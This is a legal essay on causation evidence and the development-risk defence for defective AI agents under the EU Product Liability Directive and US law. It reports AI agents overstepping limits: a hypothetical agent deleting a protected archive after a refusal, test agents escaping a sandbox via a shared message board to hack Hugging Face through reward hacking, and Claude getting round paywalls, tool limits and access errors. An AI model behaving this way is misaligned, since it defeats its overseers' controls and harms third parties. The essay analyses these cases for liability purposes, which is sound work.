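At most 2 of every 40 deletions would have happened anyway. This estimate is uncertain because the second set had so few deletions, and the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 99%. Smaller experiments can be almost useless. With 100 replays of each version, a typical result would be four deletions in one set and none in the other. Even if the two versions were equally likely to cause deletions, all four would fall in the same set about 12% of the time.

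Some American courts use similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. They ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. If it did, the exposure accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people. Here the extension multiplied the risk by 20. The replay also has an advantage over a medical study because it uses the same agent, files and request as the disputed session, whereas a medical study draws conclusions about one patient from other people.

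As in the fine-tuning comparison, the expert should add a control, here a version that replaces the real extension with a harmless one of similar length. If deletions fell just as far in this version, the mere presence of an extension would not explain them, and the expert would have to examine the real extension's instructions to the agent.

### Which factor to change

The 95% figure shows whether the extension contributed, but under the Directive it matters more whether the defect contributed too. To find out, the expert has to repair the alleged defect and leave the extension in place.

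Suppose the family claims the agent was defective because it did not ask before permanently deleting files. The table shows deletions in 1,000 replays for two kinds of extension. One misleads the agent by reporting that the folder is a duplicate. The other contains faulty code that sometimes deletes files itself.

| Extension | Agent asks first | Extension misleads the agent | Extension deletes files itself |
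|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | No | 40 | 40 |
| Removed | No | 2 | 2 |
| Installed | Yes | 1 | 39 |

Removing the extension has the same effect in both cases. But where the extension misleads the agent, adding the question prevents 39 of the 40 deletions, so 97.5% of the risk is due to the missing question. This share and the extension's share add up to far more than 100% because most of these deletions needed both causes. Where the extension deletes files itself, adding the question prevents only one deletion in 40, so the developer has good evidence that the alleged defect made almost no difference.

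A developer that reports only the first two rows can therefore make the cases look identical. The two deletions without the extension also count against the developer, because they show that the agent can destroy the archive on its own.

### Who controls the experiment

A controlled replay is the closest thing to an experiment on the disputed event that a developer can offer as evidence. It tests a specific claim about what caused the harm and can show that the claim is false. But the developer usually owns the weights, the logs and the computers, and its engineers make choices that can determine the result.

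The replay should start before the factor under test could have had any effect. Suppose the extension falsely tells the agent at step 20 that the folder is a duplicate, and the agent deletes it at step 60. If the replay starts at step 50, the false message is already in the conversation, so removing the extension may reduce deletions only from 40 to 35. The share of deletions attributed to the extension would then be 12.5% instead of 95%.

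Simulated tool replies can also distort the comparison, because the agent may suspect a test. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks with simulated tools, Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning far more often than in the original sessions. If this suspicion halves the deletions both with and without the extension, the share attributed to the extension stays at 95%. If only the version without the extension looks artificial, the agent may behave better in that version because it suspects a test, and the comparison will then overstate the extension's role.

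A neutral expert and a plan agreed in advance would limit these problems, but the family's expert should also choose some of the factors to change. In the archive case, that expert would ask for the third row of the table, which the developer has a strong incentive to leave out.

### When someone else is also to blame

Even a flawless replay may not help the developer, because under Article 13(1) a third party's act does not reduce the developer's liability if the product was also defective. If the extension misled a defective agent, the family could recover the whole loss from the developer. If the extension was defective too, the family could hold each company liable for the full amount under Article 12, and the company that paid could seek a contribution from the other under Article 14. However, if the developer had built a small company's software into the agent and had waived by contract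 its right to recover from that company, it could not seek a contribution from it.

In *Benavides*, the Florida jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver, so Tesla owed only about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. Under Article 13(1), a European court that found the car defective could not have reduced the victims' compensation because of the driver's conduct, since he was a third party.

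The developer has a better case if its agent was sound and the extension caused all the harm, but it must also show that the extension was outside its control. Under Article 8(1), a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective component that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. According to recital 18, presenting a third party's component as part of the product can count as consent, while recommending a brand does not. An extension that the developer reviewed and listed in its own shop falls between these two cases. The developer's case is also harder because, under Article 7(2)(d), a court judging the agent itself must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

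By contrast, the injured person's own fault may reduce the compensation or remove it altogether under Article 13(2). In the archive case, the developer could replay the session without the customer's instruction to "do whatever it takes". If deletions almost disappeared, the instruction clearly contributed, but the customer was not necessarily careless to type it. The court would still have to decide what a reasonable customer should have known about the risk.

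Another company may also have changed the product. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. A firm that removed the agent's safety instructions and sold the modified version under its own name would probably count as a manufacturer. It could escape liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the defect concerned a part it had not changed. An expert could test this by replaying the session on both versions. The original developer could still be liable if the defect existed before the modification. A private customer who installs an extension at home does not become a manufacturer.

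### California's bar on blaming the AI

California bars one version of the argument that something else caused the harm. Under its Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the bill, connects it to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

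The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the archive case, a Californian developer could therefore use the replay to argue that the extension caused the harm, but it could not deny responsibility on the ground that the agent had made its own decision. Recital 32 of the Directive has a similar effect, but California's rule is more direct because it forbids defendants to raise the defence.

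### Toyota and the unexplained acceleration

The dispute over Toyota's cars shows how courts handle competing explanations of an accident when nobody can recreate the event. Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick. Many drivers whose cars had suddenly sped up blamed the electronic throttle instead. Toyota replied that the throttle was not defective and that drivers had often pressed the wrong pedal.

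There was good evidence for driver error in many cases. When American regulators inspected crashed cars in 2010, the data recorders mostly showed that the driver had pressed the accelerator and had not braked, or had braked only at the last moment. The regulators also asked NASA to examine the electronics. Over ten months, its engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. They cautioned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible.

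In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma jury reached a different conclusion about one crash. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped up as she left a highway in September 2007. She was seriously injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed the driver, but the car had left long skid marks, which suggested that she was trying to stop. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that corrupted memory could shut down a task that controlled the throttle. In tests on a Camry, this kind of shutdown could leave the throttle open. Barr also testified that the car's memory lacked a form of error protection that NASA had believed it had.

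Barr could not show that this fault had occurred in Bookout's car, and it would have left no trace. In October 2013, the jury nevertheless found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Earlier that month, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota in another case of alleged unintended acceleration.

The three pieces of evidence are less contradictory than they look. The recorders showed that wrong-pedal errors were common, but not that Bookout had made one. NASA looked for a fault that could explain the complaints in general, while the jury had to decide what had probably happened in one car that left skid marks. The verdict does not prove that the software failed, but it shows that a study by a respected public body that finds no defect may not defeat a claim if physical evidence from the accident suggests there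 was one. A complete record of the computer's memory might have settled the matter, and developers of AI agents can keep such records much more easily.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In the leading American chatbot cases, the parties mostly dispute the second causal link, from the output to the harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

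The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the harmful replies followed from design choices. According to the complaint, OpenAI had a rule that made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, but replaced it with an instruction to stay in the conversation and later removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The company's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. The complaint calls the design defects "a substantial factor" in his death and alleges that his use of the product was reasonably foreseeable.

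In California, a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause of the harm, but it must be more than trivial. A defect is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described cries for help that people around him did not answer. In its filing, quoted by Futurism, the company also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

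Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant, but they don't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, because harmful replies may affect vulnerable people most. OpenAI would need evidence that he would probably have died even if ChatGPT had responded safely. Evidence of other causes can also be unfairly damaging. In parallel lawsuits against social media companies, the parties have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

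The number of safety messages means little without the rest of the record. The complaint alleges that Adam's use rose to more than 300 chats a day by April 2025, and that ChatGPT often gave no warning. A hundred referrals among thousands of messages would not make up for replies that encouraged him. The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The jury will need the full transcripts because each side has an interest in which excerpts the public sees.

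The misuse argument depends on how foreseeable it was that a distressed teenager would use the chatbot as he did. AB 316 would not prevent OpenAI from making this argument, because OpenAI would not be claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

A replay could help with the first link in this case, but not much with the second. An expert could run GPT-4o with the older refusal rule and see how it answered one of Adam's messages. But once an answer differed from the original, nobody knows what Adam would have written next. The expert would also need OpenAI's stored copy of the right version, because the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

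### The other cases against OpenAI

In the same month, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

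By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service is a central question in them, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families would still have their negligence claims, and they would have to prove causation for those too.

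Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence by its users. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, reports that people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints in September. Families of seven other victims had sued in April, alleging that OpenAI failed to notify the police about the suspected attacker. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

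American courts often hold that an unforeseeable crime breaks the chain of causation. Under the Directive, however, the gunman's crime would not reduce OpenAI's liability if a defect in ChatGPT had also caused the deaths. The victims' families would still have to establish that the defect existed and helped cause the deaths, with the help of a presumption if one applied. Even if a log recorded what ChatGPT told the gunman, replaying their conversations could not show whether he would have attacked without it.

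## Evidence that the defect could not have been discovered

A developer that can neither disprove a defect nor show that something else caused the harm may still avoid liability. Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's Directive, it must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence does not rebut the presumption of defect. In the archive case, the court would still treat the agent as defective, but the family would get nothing under the Directive and would have to rely on contract law or national fault rules.

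The developer bears the burden of proof, so any remaining doubt about what science could have revealed counts against it. The standard of proof may also be high. The defence for defects that arise after release is easier to prove because its wording includes "probable". Article 11(1)(e) lacks that word, so a German court could demand full proof that the defect was undiscoverable. However, Article 11(2) rules out the easier defence for most software, but not the defence in Article 11(1)(e).

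### Knowledge that others could reach

Recital 52 of the European Union's Directive bases the test on "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", and expressly not on what the company itself knew, so a start-up whose engineers have never read a safety paper must meet the same test as a leading laboratory.

The wording comes largely from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a company could escape liability by taking its industry's usual precautions. The Court dismissed the case, partly because no British court had yet read the statute that way. But it held that the defence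 depends on the most advanced knowledge in any field, whatever the practice in the producer's industry, and that this knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. It left national courts to decide what "accessible" means.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, thought a European producer could be expected to know of research published in an international English-language journal, but not of a study by an academic in Manchuria that appeared only in a local Chinese-language journal. He also thought a single isolated opinion that a product is dangerous could be enough to defeat the defence, a point the Court did not repeat.

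Little AI safety research is as hard to reach as the Manchurian journal. Much of it is free online, and machine translation has made a foreign language a weak reason to call research inaccessible. Findings that a rival company keeps secret are a harder case, but they are probably not accessible to other developers. A company could hardly call its own secret findings inaccessible, because they prove that the defect could be discovered.

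### The date that counts

Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, while recital 59 includes both times, joined by "or". Control lasts as long as the developer can supply updates, so a developer may control a model on its own servers until it shuts the model down.

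Suppose the archive agent went on sale in March 2027 and deleted the photographs that September.

| When the relevant knowledge became accessible | If only the release date counts | If the period of control counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| June 2027 | Defence may succeed | Defence fails |
| October 2027 | Defence may succeed | Unclear, because the text sets no end date |

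The family can argue that the release date applies to products that leave the developer's control and the later period to those that don't. A developer will reply that "or" lets it choose the release date and that a recital cannot override an article, but the family's reading is more sensible. Knowledge normally accumulates, so a developer that could prove a defect undiscoverable throughout the period of control could usually prove it for the release date too. If developers could always choose, the later period would add almost nothing. It would also be odd to let them choose the release date for a defect introduced by an update, since nobody could have discovered at release a defect that did not yet exist.

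That reading needs a limit, because the accident usually reveals the defect. If knowledge gained from the accident counted, the defence would be useless for any product still under the manufacturer's control. A court would probably count only knowledge available before the harm occurred. Even then, a paper published the day before the harm could defeat the defence, although no engineer could have repaired the agent in time, because the article's test is only whether the defect could be discovered.

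### States that exclude the defence

Article 18 lets member states hold developers liable even for undiscoverable defects. A state may keep an existing rule of this kind if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the undiscoverable-defect defence for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. If Finland keeps its rule, a Finnish family with the same loss would not have to argue about the state of science.

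New exclusions must meet stricter conditions. They must cover only specific categories of products, serve a public interest such as public security or public health, and be proportionate. The state must send its proposal to the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government could try to exclude the defence for AI agents that control computers, but it would have to explain why they need a different rule from other software.

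### The act or the tendency

The defence covers "defectiveness" that nobody could have discovered. In the archive case, the developer would define the defect narrowly, as this agent's use of a maintenance program to delete a protected folder. No one had seen that before. The family would define it more broadly, as a tendency to work around restrictions, which people had seen in other agents.

Courts disagreed on a similar point under the 1985 directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to find it in a particular bag. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1995 about a refillable water bottle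 that exploded because of a fine crack. Bottlers knew that such cracks occurred, so it did not matter that inspection had missed this one. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence where a transfusion had infected a patient with HIV, because no practicable test would have revealed the virus in that donation.

Under the English and German approach, the defence fails if the tendency was known, even if nobody could have predicted the deletion. Under the Dutch approach, the developer could still win by showing that no test would have exposed the fault in its agent. No court has applied either approach to AI. The German precedent would matter most to the family, but the developer could distinguish it because the bottle in that case had a production fault, while the agent worked as trained.

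General knowledge that neural networks can behave unexpectedly should not be enough to defeat the defence in Article 11(1)(e). Everyone who builds them knows this, so no AI developer could ever use the defence. Recital 32, which keeps manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour, could be read to support that result. But the recital explains how courts should assess whether a product is defective, and lawmakers who wanted to exclude learning systems from the defence could have done so in Article 11(2). It is more workable to require a tendency specific enough for an engineer to test.

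The choice of definition also affects how much testing is needed to find the fault. Suppose only one session in 10,000 combines a refused deletion with a usable maintenance program, and the agent misuses the program in 1% of those. The overall failure rate is then one in a million, so an engineer testing ordinary sessions would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An engineer who knew that agents look for ways around refusals, and set up both conditions, would need about 300 runs for the same chance.

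### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The events of 2026 are a good test of the defence because they show what people knew and when. The events themselves would not have led to claims under the Directive, since the victims were organisations and the models were mostly running in internal tests.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards and without authorised internet access. The agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server and to reach the internet through it. Some then looked on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, for answers to their exercises. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios'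 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR later counted roughly 700 agents that had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, two days after a security alert led it to the agents. Its first statement called the breakout "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). A developer could quote that phrase to argue that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour.

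OpenAI's August report makes the phrase much less useful. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. OpenAI concluded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

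In a product liability case, a developer could not rely on its leaders having missed the warning, because one team's observation is enough to show that the behaviour was discoverable. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of tools and systems increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. It attributes much of the incident to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means, and cites examples of this from a decade ago.

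OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor for its review using what the investigation revealed, which weakens this as evidence that the defect could have been discovered with the tools available before the break-in.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

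OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the July review had missed.

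A claimant would argue that the fault was discoverable all along, because it took only a day to find once somebody looked. The developer could answer that nobody had a reason to look until OpenAI gave them one in July. But the defence depends on whether the fault could have been discovered with existing knowledge, and the transcripts had been on Anthropic's computers for months.

Anthropic's view of the cause also changed. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told they had no internet access and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, and considered the incidents more serious than the cases in its earlier system cards. A claimant would stress that Anthropic had already disclosed these tendencies, and Anthropic would respond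 that the earlier cases were less serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a different group of cases, including Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade its own tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)).

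Anthropic observed these actions during its evaluations and internal use. It concluded that they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Is working around a restriction a known hazard?

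The October cases matter more to the archive developer than the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that looks for a way past a paywall or a tool limit is much more like one whose deletion is refused. An agent that breaks into servers during a hacking exercise is doing a version of what its testers asked.

Other evidence also suggests that the defect could have been discovered. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission and taken risky actions in coding tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, lists "restriction circumvention" among the behaviours that the company's monitoring counts, so the company probably knew of it. In OpenAI's September test of Astra, which measured almost exactly the tendency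 in question, the model looked for ways around "access denied" errors in 19% of runs. After the summer's incidents, a commentator named Gan, quoted by Chan in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, said that people "should not be surprised" when an agent left to choose its own methods goes beyond what they intended.

The developer can fairly reply that most of the serious incidents involved models without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in the ChatGPT product could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A finding about one model may also not apply to another. In Anthropic's three July incidents, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Some of the early warnings also came from fictional scenarios,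 such as the dilemmas in an Anthropic study, which are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when tidying a disk.

These replies show that a particular agent may not have the fault, but they do not show that its developer could not have discovered it. By the end of October 2026, public reports had described the tendency and a published test had measured it, so a competent engineer could have built a similar test for file deletion. The defence would probably fail in the archive case under the English and German approach. All of this knowledge also predates the first products the Directive covers, so the dispute about dates makes no difference for this hazard.

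The defence is more promising for a hazard that nobody has described. For example, a developer would have a credible argument if two kinds of training data interacted to change an agent's behaviour, no researcher had studied that interaction, and no existing test could have revealed it.

### Why testing can hurt the defence

A developer that barely tested its agent cannot show that the defect was undiscoverable, because more testing might have found it. Thorough testing is better evidence, but it leaves many more records. If one of 50,000 transcripts shows the agent trying an administrator tool after a refusal, a claimant can present it as proof that the defect was discoverable, even if no employee ever read it.

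Ambiguous hints are harder to judge. An engineer might have written "agent got past the lock somehow, probably a test bug" without investigating further. If the test did have a bug, the note is irrelevant. The developer should have someone investigate such notes at the time and record the result, because an explanation written after the accident will look like an excuse.

Keeping fewer records would rarely help a developer, because it needs them to meet its burden of proof, and the claimant can also rely on what other companies and researchers found. Large laboratories face the most difficulty because they run the most tests, which give them both the best evidence that a fault was hard to find and the greatest chance of having seen it.

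### State-of-the-art rules in the United States

American states treat unknowable risks differently. Where a design claim depends on a foreseeable risk, as under the *Restatement (Third)*, the plaintiff usually must prove foreseeability, whereas the Directive puts the equivalent burden on the developer. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's Supreme Court let asbestos makers defend a failure-to-warn claim with evidence that the danger was neither known nor knowable from the best scientific knowledge available. New Jersey's Supreme Court had rejected such evidence in a 1982 asbestos case but narrowed that ruling two years later.

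Missouri's statute is closer to the Directive because the defendant must prove that the danger was unknown and could not reasonably have been discovered. But the defence applies only to strict liability for failure to warn, and the word "reasonably" makes it easier to prove than the standard in recital 52. Under American law, knowledge is usually judged as of the time of sale, although many states also require sellers to warn customers about some dangers they learn of later.

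### Evidence that could support the defence

The most basic evidence is a dated survey of what others knew. Before each release, the developer could search research papers, system cards, incident reports and technical forums for hazards of similar products, record its search terms and lodge a digest of the results with a time-stamping service. The results depend heavily on the search terms. In early 2027, a search for agents that delete family photographs would have found nothing, but a search for agents that circumvent access controls would have found the reports described above. The family's expert should therefore repeat the search with different terms.

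An independent expert can then give an opinion on whether that knowledge would have led anyone to discover the fault. Hindsight is a problem because an expert who knows about the accident will easily see the warning signs. An expert paid by the developer has an incentive to say the fault could not have been discovered.

Other people's failure to find the defect is more convincing, provided that they tested the relevant behaviour. If several laboratories had tested how similar agents behave when refused permission, and had published results showing no fault, the developer could argue that even specialists had missed the defect. Clean results from teams looking for something else, including red teams, would add little.

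A court could also order a blind trial. A neutral expert would give several teams the original agent and only the literature available on the relevant date, and ask them to look for dangerous behaviour without telling them what had happened. If even one team found the defect, that would be strong evidence that it was discoverable. If every team failed, that would support the developer but would not prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Five independent teams that each had a 40% chance of finding it would all miss it about 8% of the time. In the archive case, the literature would include OpenAI's "access denied" test, and a team that read about it would probably test early on how the agent responds when a deletion is refused.
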